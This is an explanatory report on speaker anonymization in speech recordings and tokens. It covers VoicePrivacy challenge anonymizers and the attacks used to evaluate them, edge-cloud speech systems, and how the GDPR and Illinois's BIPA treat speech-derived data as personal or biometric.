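Entrants build a program that changes the voice in a recording but keeps the words and the emotion. Since 2024, the program has had to choose a new voice for each utterance independently, or give everyone the same one. In their report on the 2024 contest, Tomashenko and colleagues describe how they then attack it:

1. The entrant runs 104,014 LibriSpeech utterances by 921 readers through the program, and the organisers train an ECAPA-TDNN network to recognise the readers from the results.
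2. The attacker takes several known utterances from each of 29 other readers, anonymizes them too, and averages each reader's speaker embeddings.
3. The network compares these averages with embeddings of new anonymized utterances, using 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs.
4. The organisers calculate the EER for women and men separately and average the two.

A speech recogniser trained on ordinary recordings then measures the word error rate (WER). An emotion recogniser labels acted conversations as angry, happy, sad or neutral. Its score is the share it gets right for each emotion, averaged over the four, so guessing gives 25%. The original recordings have an EER of 4.6%, a WER of 1.85% and an emotion score of 71%.

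The VoicePrivacy organisers call this informed attacker "semi-informed". *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) explains that the attacker has the anonymizer but not the random numbers used for each utterance. Champion's thesis *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) argues that this is the most realistic attacker, because people can anonymize their own speech only if the software is public. A "lazy-informed" attacker also anonymizes the known recordings, but uses a verifier that was never trained on anonymized speech.

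The extra training that separates a semi-informed attacker from a lazy-informed one can matter more than the choice of anonymizer. *Stream-Voice-Anon* (2026) compares two real-time voice anonymizers, one of them based on a neural codec. Both had EERs of about 47% against a lazy-informed attacker, but 19% and 22% against a semi-informed one.

### How the original voice returns during synthesis

Many neural anonymizers split speech into pitch, content features from a speech recogniser, and a speaker embedding, then replace the embedding and synthesise new speech from all three. In *Speaker Anonymization Using Neural Audio Codec Language Models*, Panariello, Nespoli and colleagues (2023) argue that this would work only if the embedding contained everything that identifies the speaker. The pitch and content features also carry traces of the speaker, which the synthesiser puts back into the output.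 A speaker embedding computed from the output therefore differs from the one given to the synthesiser, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

Suppose voices lie along a scale on which two real people are usually several units apart. The anonymizer gives Anna and Ben the same new voice, at 5, but Anna's content features shift the output to 5.3 and Ben's shift it to 5.1. A ready-made verifier will treat the two as one person, but a network trained on the anonymizer's output can learn to tell them apart by the 0.2 difference. Picking a random new voice for each utterance makes the attack harder, because the new voices vary far more than these shifts do. But with enough examples, a network can learn to disregard much of that variation.

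*The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, describes a baseline system that keeps the pitch, takes unquantized content features from a HuBERT-based encoder, and replaces only the speaker embedding. The system gave no measurable protection. Averaged over four languages, the attacker's EER was 2.4%, lower than the 5.5% on the original recordings. The anonymizer can't have added information about the speaker, so the attacker's network was probably better suited to synthetic speech than to natural speech.

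### Anonymizing with a codec language model

Panariello and colleagues tried to block this route with tokens. Their system doesn't pass content features to the synthesiser. It uses content tokens as a script from which a language model generates new acoustic tokens:

1. A HuBERT-based encoder turns the recording into content tokens s, from a vocabulary of 10,000.
2. The system randomly picks one of 130 voice prompts. Each prompt is a sequence of EnCodec tokens ã from another person's recording.
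3. A transformer reads both sequences and predicts new tokens for EnCodec's first two codebooks, one at a time.
4. A second transformer fills in the other six codebooks.
5. EnCodec's decoder turns the new tokens into sound.

In the third step, the transformer gives each possible token a in codebook q at time t a probability

$$p(a_{q,t}\mid s,\ \tilde a,\ \text{acoustic tokens generated so far})$$

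The calculation does not use the recording's own acoustic tokens, so the original voice can reach the output only through the content tokens. Panariello and colleagues used ready-made parts from Bark, a text-to-speech program, and did not need to train anything.

Against the 2022 contest's attacker, the system had an equal error rate of 28.5% on LibriSpeech, compared with 17.5% for an earlier anonymizer with quantized content features. The word error rate rose from 4.2% to 7.5%, perhaps because the later EnCodec codebooks copy noise as well as the voice from the prompt's recording.

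The content tokens carry more than words. The output's pitch correlated with the original's at about 0.7, even though the system never passes pitch on. Some of this pitch pattern can be predicted from the sentence, but the tokens probably supplied part of it. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens also leaves far more room for voice-dependent variants of the same sound than the 1,000 cluster centres in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, which were already enough to identify most speakers.

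### Quantizing the output of a speech recogniser

The other token-based approach keeps the older three-part design but quantizes the content features. In the version the contest organisers call B5, a wav2vec 2.0 model with three extra layers learns to recognise phones in context. The last of these layers has a bottleneck of 256 numbers, which the system quantizes with a codebook to reduce the information they carry about the speaker's voice.

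A synthesiser then combines the quantized vectors with the original pitch and a label that selects one of 247 training voices. The pitch is an obvious weak point. The contest entry T12-5 is B5 with a smoother pitch curve, made by moving each value towards the average of its neighbours. For example, a value of 220 Hz in a stretch that averages 200 Hz drops to 210 Hz if the two are weighted equally. Another entry, T25-1, uses the same kind of quantized content but takes the melody and voice from another person's recording with a similar emotion.

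### The 2024 results and later attacks

The 2024 contest received 36 systems from 13 teams, and six of them had EERs of at least 40%. The highest, 49.5%, came from a system that transcribes the speech and synthesises the text in a new voice. It preserved the words well, with a WER of 3.75%, but its emotion score was only 30.6%. A codec-based system called T10-2 appeared to offer the best compromise, with an EER of 40.4%, a WER of 3.2% and an emotion score of 60.8%. T10-2 replaces the speaker vector with a mixture of an average voice s̄ and a random one ŝ:

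$$s_{\text{anon}}=0.8\,\bar s+0.2\,\hat s$$

However, Tomashenko and colleagues noted that T10-2's designers had anonymized the attacker's training data differently from the test data. They warned that this could have weakened the attacker and made the system look safer than it was.

The organisers then invited teams to attack seven of the systems. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) report that the best of 55 submissions lowered the EERs by 7 to 18 percentage points, a relative drop of 25 to 44%. They conclude that the 2024 contest overestimated privacy, although the best anonymizers still had EERs above 25% and so offered moderate protection.

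Two later attackers achieved lower EERs against most anonymizers. *VoxATtack* (2025) combines the audio with a transcript of what the speaker said. *DAST* (Arefeen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) combines an ordinary spectrogram with WavLM features and trains the network in three stages. The table gives the EER for each anonymizer and attacker.

| System | How it changes the voice | Contest attacker | Leading 2025 entry | *VoxATtack* | Arefeen and colleagues |
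|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | Synthesis from a phonetic transcript | 27.3% | 20.5% | 19.9% | 15.7% |
| B4 | Codec language model | 30.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% | 13.8% |
| B5 | Quantized bottleneck, original pitch | 34.3% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 19.2% |
| T12-5 | B5 with smoothed pitch | 42.8% | 25.6% | 30.3% | 18.9% |
| T25-1 | Quantized bottleneck, new melody and voice | 42.1% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 20.8% |
| T10-2 | Neural codec, mixed speaker vector | 40.4% | 22.5% | 25.1% | 7.0% |
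| T8-5 | Resynthesised transcript or voice converter, chosen at random | 41.3% | 26.4% | 28.7% | 25.9% |

The ranking of the systems changed as well as their level of protection. Smoothing the pitch gave T12-5 a lead of more than eight points over B5 against the contest's own attacker, but none against the newest one. The smoothing seems to have made a particular network less accurate without removing much information about the speaker. B4, the codec language model, did better than B3 against the first attacker but worse against every later one. T10-2 fell from among the best systems to the worst.

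These EERs partly reflect what the attacker can learn from the words, which are unusually revealing about the speaker in LibriSpeech. However, Franzreb and colleagues got the EER down to only 34.8% on re-spoken LibriSpeech, where the words were almost the only clue. An EER of 14 or 19% therefore suggests that B4 and B5 preserve a good deal of information about the speaker besides the words.

### What made the attackers stronger

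Better input features explain much of the improvement. Arefeen and colleagues trained their network architecture on each anonymizer's output, once with an ordinary spectrogram and once with WavLM features. The EERs were 7 to 17 points lower with WavLM. WavLM's layers also capture patterns that span whole words, which an anonymizer that only disguises the spectrum may leave intact.

The other main improvement came from training on voice-converted speech. Because voice converters work much like anonymizers, Arefeen and colleagues trained the network to identify the original speaker of each of 2.6 million utterances produced by eight voice converters. None of these converters was among the seven anonymizers in the test. The next table shows how each kind of training speech affected the EER.

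| Speech used to train the attacker | B4 | B5 | T10-2 | T8-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 45.6% | 48.9% | 34.4% | 44.4% |
| Voice-converted speech | 18.6% | 28.7% | 8.5% | 31.8% |
| Output of the anonymizer under attack | 16.7% | 22.8% | 24.7% | 27.2% |
| All three, in that order | 13.8% | 19.2% | 7.0% | 25.9% |

An attacker who had not trained on a particular anonymizer's output could do nearly as well as one who had. Keeping the software secret would therefore give little protection against such an attacker, although the test still ran the known recordings through the anonymizer.

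Unusually, the attacker trained only on T10-2's output did worse against T10-2 (24.7% EER) than the one trained only on other systems (8.5%). Arefeen and colleagues suggest that this is because some of the eight converters resemble T10-2. The faulty training data may be another reason. If the designers processed the attacker's training set differently from the test set, a network trained on it would learn clues that didn't apply in the test. The full attacker's results fit this explanation, as it did slightly better on T10-2 with a tenth of the training data (6.7%) than with all of it (7.0%).

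Panariello, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation*, examine this kind of error in general. A poorly trained verifier produces a high EER, so the EER alone doesn't show whether the anonymizer or the verifier is responsible.

Other attackers improved in different ways. The leading 2025 entry started with a network that already recognised speakers in ordinary speech and adjusted a small number of added weights for each anonymizer. The team that did best against T8-5 trained its network on a mixture of datasets with random blocks of time and frequency hidden, so it couldn't depend on any one part of the sound. One entry that broke the rules used only text.

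### The 2026 contest

The organisers adopted the attacker of Arefeen and colleagues for the 2026 contest. The 2024 attacker compared only speakers of the same sex. The 2026 attacker also compares women with men, because a real attacker wouldn't know whether the anonymizer had changed the speaker's apparent sex. The attacker can easily reject these mixed pairs if the anonymizer leaves the speaker's sex recognisable.

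A second track tests one anonymizer on French, Spanish, English and German. Miao and colleagues published results for their own baseline systems against the new attacker. BM1 is the HuBERT-based system that replaces only the speaker embedding. BM2 and BM3 transcribe the speech and synthesise it again, but BM2 also keeps the original timing and a randomly altered version of the original pitch and loudness.

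| Track | System | EER | WER | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Original recordings | 3.9% | 1.8% | 71.1% |
| English | B3 | 16.9% | 4.3% | 35.2% |
| English | B4 | 14.3% | 5.9% | 42.8% |
| English | B5 | 21.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% |
| Four languages | Original recordings | 5.5% | 5.7% | 78.9% |
| Four languages | BM1 | 2.4% | 10.0% | 32.4% |
| Four languages | BM2 | 11.8% | 31.0% | 29.0% |
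| Four languages | BM3 | 40.5% | 22.0% | 24.8% |

The contest again ranks systems in four categories, for EERs of at least 10, 20, 30 and 40%. In 2024, B4 and B5 both qualified for the 30% category. With the new attacker, B5 only just qualifies for the 20% category, and B4 drops to the 10% category.

The difference between BM2 and BM3 shows how much the original timing, pitch and loudness can reveal about a speaker's identity. In BM3, the synthesiser generates all three, which raised the average EER by almost 29 points. This change also removed all the emotion that the recogniser could detect.

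BM3's average combines EERs of 46 to 47% in French, Spanish and German with a much lower 22.7% in English. Since BM3 passes on only a transcript, the English attacker was probably using the words to identify speakers. The recordings in all four languages come from audiobooks, but the attacker's network had trained on converted speech from English ones, which may have made it better at recognising an English book than a French one.

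### Why an average error can hide exposed people

A simple example shows how large a recognisable minority a high EER can hide. Suppose the attacker recognises a fraction f of same-speaker pairs with certainty and can only guess about the rest. At a threshold that accepts a fraction E of different-speaker pairs, the attacker misses (1 − f)(1 − E) of the same-speaker pairs. The two error rates are equal when

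$$(1-f)(1-E)=E\quad\Longrightarrow\quad E=\frac{1-f}{2-f}$$

If f is one third, the EER is exactly 40%, so a system could reach the contest's top category even if an attacker could recognise a third of the pairs with certainty.

T8-5 may come close to this situation. It randomly sends some utterances through transcription and resynthesis, which gives an EER of 49.5% when used alone, and the others through a type of voice converter that typically gives an EER of 10% or less. The 2024 EER of 41.3% is for the mixture, so it doesn't measure the risk to someone whose recording went through the converter. An attacker who could tell which method produced each recording would know to concentrate on the converted ones.

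Averages across groups have the same problem. On the original recordings, the contest's attacker had an EER of 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men. One codec-based entry in 2024 had EERs of 34% for women and 20% for men, so its published average of 27% didn't match the result for either group.

Some researchers therefore want to replace or supplement the EER. *VoxGuard* (2025) proposes counting how many people an attacker can identify with very few false accepts. This measure would reveal the problem in the example with f = 1/3, because the attacker could identify a third of the pairs with no false accepts.

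An attacker can also rank candidates. Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems*, tested five real-time anonymizers on telephone calls by 223 people. Three had almost the same EER, about 35%. When the attacker searched the original recordings for the closest match, it found the right speaker 12.3% of the time for one of these three, VOXLET, and 3.0% for each of the other two. Chance was 0.5%.

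In the search, the right speaker appeared among the 50 closest recordings about 11% of the time for the two most private systems, against 21% by chance. This doesn't mean that the systems were safer than random, because the 50 recordings may include several from the same person and so represent only a few candidates.

Seo and colleagues' 2026 follow-up added more speakers, accents and measures. The table's third column shows how often the closest original recording came from the right speaker. The fourth shows how often a classifier put a man's and a woman's recording in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5.

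| System | EER | Right speaker ranked first | Sex recognised | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOXLET | 27.8% | 24.9% | 0.86 | 24% |
| RASP | 38.9% | 8.1% | 0.92 | 44% |
| Baseline | 39.6% | 4.9% | 0.57 | – |
| SHADOW | 45.4% | 3.1% | 0.96 | 37% |
| PHORTRESS | 49.8% | 1.5% | 0.46 | 70% |

SHADOW uses a language model to generate EnCodec tokens, much like B4, and then changes the voice with a separate converter. It had the second-best EER, but its output revealed the speaker's sex almost as clearly as the original recordings, which scored 0.97, and also revealed some information about accent. PHORTRESS hid identity, sex and accent almost completely, but speech recognisers had a word error rate of 70% on its output.

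SHADOW also gives each speaker a consistent new voice, as the programme's sponsor wanted. This lets an attacker match two anonymized recordings of the same person with an EER of only 5.5%. The 2024 and 2026 VoicePrivacy contests don't allow a separate fixed voice for each speaker, so their EERs and SHADOW's measure different things.

Both of these studies also used ready-made verifiers, so PHORTRESS's 49.8% is more comparable to the first row of the training table than to the last. A network trained on PHORTRESS's output might do much better.

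Šterns, Bäckstrom and colleagues (2026) argue in *Linkage-Based Adversarial Framework for Voice Privacy Evaluation* that replacing the EER won't solve the problem by itself. Any score applies to one combination of anonymizer, dataset and attacker, so it can't serve as a fixed property of the anonymizer. They suggest that researchers publish the similarity scores for all same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, along with a description of the attack. Others could then calculate any measure they prefer, including future ones, without the recordings. But a better measure can't make up for a weak attacker, because it is calculated from that attacker's scores.

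### What this means for tests of speech tokens

Many papers on speech tokens decode the tokens and run a ready-made verifier on the result, as Tura-Vecino and colleagues did in their ranking test. This can make protection look much stronger than it is. Against the two token-based baselines, B4 and B5, an attacker trained only on ordinary speech had EERs of 45.6% and 48.9%, close to guessing. With the full training, the same network reached 13.8% and 19.2%.

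Readers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the full training lowered the EER by 32 points for B4 but by only 18 for T8-5. B4 looked slightly safer than T8-5 against the ready-made verifier, but T8-5 was much safer against the trained attacker. A comparison between tokenizers can be wrong in the same way, even if every tokenizer is tested against the same verifier.

A stronger test can be run with modest computing power and little data from the system being tested. Arefeen and colleagues first trained their network on ordinary and converted speech, then reached an EER of 14.8% by training it on about 5,200 utterances of B4's output. Without the earlier training, the same amount of data gave an EER of 34.3%. They ran their experiments on a single graphics card. A tokenizer's designer could start from a similar network and train it on a few thousand decoded recordings.

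Even this would test only the decoded sound, and an attacker who has the tokens is in a better position. In B4, the random voice prompt hides some of what the content tokens reveal. An attacker who receives the content tokens directly can analyze them without the prompt, or can add a prompt, generate the speech and run the same attack. The lowest EER this attacker can achieve on these recordings is therefore at most 13.8%, and it may be much lower.

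## Systems that send tokens instead of audio, and the law

Two systems from 2026 send features computed from a person's speech, instead of the recording, to a cloud server. One describes the speaker's emotions in words, and the other translates speech. Their developers present keeping the recording on the device as a privacy benefit.

### An emotion captioner that asks the cloud for help

Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Speech Emotion Captioning*, use a small model on the device to draft a caption about how the speaker feels. The model writes one text token at a time, each a word or part of a word. The device measures the model's uncertainty about token i by its entropy:

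$$H_i=-\sum_{k}p_i(k)\log p_i(k)$$

Here p_i(k) is the probability the model gives to candidate k. The entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more candidates. The model drafts blocks of three to seven tokens. If the entropy of any token in a block exceeds a threshold, the device sends the server the block, the caption so far, and compact audio features. A model ten times as large then checks the block from left to right. It accepts each token that ranks among its own 20 most likely choices, replaces the first one that doesn't, and discards the rest.

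On 332 English recordings, the captions scored 44.7 for word overlap with human-written ones, compared with 36.7 for the small model alone and 48.2 for the large one. Xue and colleagues report that only 18.2% of drafted tokens went to the server and argue that this improves the balance between privacy and usefulness.

However, these tokens are pieces of the caption, not the speech, so the 18.2% doesn't measure how much audio information leaves the device. It also understates how much of the caption leaves the device. Suppose a caption has ten blocks of five tokens, and the device requests the server's help with the third and ninth. By this measure, the device has sent 20% of the tokens. But it sends the ninth block with the 40 tokens before it, so the server has received 45 of the 50.

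Xue and colleagues do not report the share of recordings for which the device sends any audio features, or the size of those features, which would be more useful figures. They acknowledge that the features may retain some information about the speaker or the words, but they did not run an attack to test this.

### A translator that sends 40 vectors

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter- and Bandwidth-Efficient Edge-cloud Many-to-Many Speech-to-Text Translation*, divide a translation model between the device and the cloud. The device runs Whisper's encoder and an adapter that condenses up to 30 seconds of speech into 80 vectors, or 40 in the smaller version. A language model in the cloud turns these into text in any of 45 languages. Du and colleagues call the vectors "speech tokens", but they don't come from a codebook. Each contains 768 numbers of 16 bits, so the smaller version sends

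$$\frac{40\times768\times16\text{ bits}}{30\text{ s}}\approx16.4\text{ kbit/s}$$

This is about 16 times less than uncompressed audio. The device always sends the same number of vectors, so the saving shrinks for shorter clips and disappears below 1.92 seconds. Across 647 test clips, the vectors took up 38 MB and the audio 392 MB.

Ordinary audio compression can reach similarly low bitrates. Thakur and colleagues verified speakers with an equal error rate (EER) of 1.44% from speech compressed with Opus at 12 kbit/s, so the small size of the vectors is not evidence that they hide the speaker.

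Du and colleagues describe their design as data minimisation because the original waveform never reaches the cloud. They tried one attack, in which they trained a network to rebuild a spectrogram from the 40 vectors. The example they show was noisy and unintelligible, which they consider preliminary evidence that an attacker would struggle to recover the speech.

But the cloud model already recovers the words from the same vectors, producing a transcript in the original language and then the translation. The failed reconstruction therefore reflects the limits of that particular network, not an absence of the words from the vectors.

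Du and colleagues did not test whether the vectors identify the speaker. The averaged output of a Whisper encoder usually identifies the speaker, at least in a small group, and it is unclear how much of this information the adapter removes. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may expose the speaker or the words, and leave tests of stronger attacks to future work.

### What these designs protect

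Both systems are still better for privacy than uploading every recording. The server never holds a file that an employee could play or a thief could post online. The captioner doesn't need the cloud when the small model's confidence stays high throughout. The translator can upload its vectors once and reuse them for several languages.

That reuse requires the server to keep the vectors, at least for a while. If someone can identify the speaker from them, the operator needs to protect and delete them much as it would a recording.

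Data minimisation is also a legal duty. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose. A company that minimises personal data still has to follow the rest of the GDPR unless it can show that the data are anonymous.

### What makes data personal

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, explains how to apply this definition in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). Under the draft, the first question is whether the information relates to a person, and the second is whether anyone can identify that person. If the answer to either is no, the data are anonymous.

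Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. A transcript relates to the speaker through its content. Data from a sensor that registers only whether a one-person office is occupied could relate to the person who works there through its effect, if the employer uses it to check when that person takes breaks.

According to the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. One of its examples is "the one with the northern accent". A company that recognises a returning caller by voice and offers a higher price has therefore identified that caller, even if it never learns their name.

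### The ruling in EDPS v SRB

Whether a person is identifiable can depend on who holds the data, as the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed in September 2025. In that case, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular about possible compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people.

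The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, decided that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed. The Court of Justice announced its ruling in a press release, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). It made three main findings:

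- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
- Data with codes in place of names are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them.
- The SRB had to tell people about Deloitte even if Deloitte couldn't identify them, because this duty depends on what the SRB could do when it collected the comments.

The judgment, which Lexploria republishes, sets two conditions for the second finding. The recipient must be unable to undo the protection and unable to identify people by other means, such as comparing the data with other information. A means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work.

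The Court did not decide whether Deloitte could identify anyone, because the SRB's duty applied either way. The Court set aside the 2023 judgment and sent the case back to the lower court (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). Chiara (2025) describes the Court's view of identifiability as relative in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*.

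This approach may be less useful than it seems for companies that share speech tokens. The SRB could withhold the list that matched codes to names. For a voice, any other recording of the speaker can serve the same purpose, and the company can't withhold a podcast or video that is already online.

Data can also be personal for a cloud provider that can't identify users itself. According to the EDPB, a provider that processes data on a client's behalf has to judge from the client's position whether people are identifiable. If a translation app links each request to a user account, the 40 vectors are personal data for the app's developer, and therefore also for the cloud provider it hires.

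### A proposed change to the definition

The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* describes the proposed standard as "entity-relative", meaning identifiability would depend on the organisation holding the data. In a joint opinion from February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS strongly urged lawmakers to reject the change. They think it goes beyond the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow the definition, according to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*.

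Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also opposes changing the definition, according to a July report by Tar, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026). National governments agreed on their position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes or taking similar measures. The governments must still negotiate with the Parliament, so the existing definition and the Court's interpretation remain in force.

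### Three tests for anonymous data

The EDPB's draft guidelines also set out three technical tests. According to McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, these update the singling-out, linkability and inference tests that European regulators published in 2014.

- **No record isolation:** No combination of values in the data is unique to one person.
- **No linkage:** Nobody can match a record to the same person's record in another dataset "with certainty or high likelihood", in the wording of William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*.
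- **No inference:** Nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that could affect them and that they couldn't have worked out from general knowledge.

Data that pass all three tests are anonymous, but data that fail any of them need further analysis, because a unique record doesn't necessarily reveal whose it is. The final version of the guidelines may differ from the draft, which was open for consultation until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

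### Applying the tests to a content stream

Suppose a company converts its customer-service calls into tokens with the Universal Speech Codec. It keeps only the first codebook, deletes the account numbers attached to the calls, and gives the tokens to a laboratory that trains speech models for its own purposes.

The stream fails the first test because two callers will practically never produce the same sequence of tokens. A five-minute call produces 7,500 tokens, each with 16,384 possible values.

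The result of the second test is uncertain. The laboratory could run recordings of known people through the same codec and look for matching voices. Tura-Vecino and colleagues found such matching difficult, but they tested a weaker attacker than the laboratory could be. The laboratory could train on the codec's output, use whole calls, and compare the callers' choice of words as well as their voices.

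The third test is the hardest to pass because the laboratory can decode the tokens and transcribe the words. If a caller gives their name and mentions an illness, changing the voice won't hide that personal information. One such caller is enough to keep the dataset from being anonymous, since the EDPB requires the risk to be insignificant for every person in it, which an average EER can't show.

A contract that forbids the laboratory from identifying callers would help, but the EDPB doesn't treat it as equivalent to a legal prohibition. The EDPB also warns against assuming that a recipient has no motive to identify people. The company must consider what the laboratory could pay someone else to do, and whether hackers could steal the tokens.

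The tokens therefore remain personal data for the company, which has the original calls. They are probably also personal data for the laboratory, at least until the company removes identifying words and tests whether a trained attacker can recognise the voices. Even then, the result could be disputed, because the EDPB requires the risk of identification to be "insignificant" but doesn't specify a corresponding EER or identification rate. No court or regulator appears to have decided whether speech tokens are personal data.

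Even if the tokens were anonymous for the laboratory, the company would still need a legal basis for making them, because converting the audio uses personal data. It would also have to tell callers about the conversion, and shouldn't call the tokens anonymous while someone can still identify the callers.

### When tokens are biometric data

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Article 9 prohibits using such data to uniquely identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

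A bank that compares speaker embeddings to verify its customers clearly falls under Article 9. A translator that sends vectors only to obtain a translation probably doesn't, because the vectors aren't used to identify anyone. But Article 9 also protects information about health, religion and political opinions, so it may still apply to the words being translated.

A laboratory might sort anonymous calls by voice so that its model learns from many different speakers. This distinguishes individuals without naming them, and it is unsettled whether that counts as unique identification. It is also unsettled whether content tokens are biometric data if they could identify a speaker but nobody uses them to do so.

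### Voiceprints in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lists "voiceprint" as a biometric identifier, alongside fingerprints and scans of the face, hand, retina and iris, but doesn't define the term. It also covers information based on an identifier and used to identify someone, however a company converts or stores it, so turning a voiceprint into tokens wouldn't by itself avoid the law.

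A company must explain in writing why it is collecting a voiceprint and how long it will keep it, and must obtain a written release. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent and $5,000 if it is intentional or reckless. Since a 2024 amendment, a person can recover damages only once when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier in the same way.

Courts have had to decide which measurements of a voice or face the act covers. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a federal judge in Illinois allowed a lawsuit over an automated drive-through assistant to proceed because he found it plausible that the assistant collected voiceprints when it analyzed customers' voices. At this early stage, the judge ruled only on the complaint and did not decide whether McDonald's had broken the law.

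In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court read the act more narrowly. It held that the act didn't cover "face signatures", strings of numbers that Facebook computed from photographs, because they couldn't identify anyone. If courts apply the same reasoning to speech, a case about tokens could depend on whether an expert can identify speakers from them. Many of the attacks on content tokens and sensor features would then be relevant evidence, although identifying speakers among 40 known candidates might not persuade a court that the tokens can identify a stranger.

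Processing data on the device can also affect whether a company is liable. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected claims over fingerprint and face data that stayed on users' phones, because Apple neither possessed nor collected the data. A translator's developer could make the same argument about a waveform that stays on the device, but not about vectors its server receives.

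A newer lawsuit, *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, filed in December 2025, concerns a service that records and transcribes online meetings. The plaintiff alleges that the service's speaker-recognition feature creates voiceprints of participants who never agreed to this. Because that feature is meant to tell speakers apart, even a ruling against the company might not settle whether tokens meant only to carry words are voiceprints. No court appears to have decided that question.
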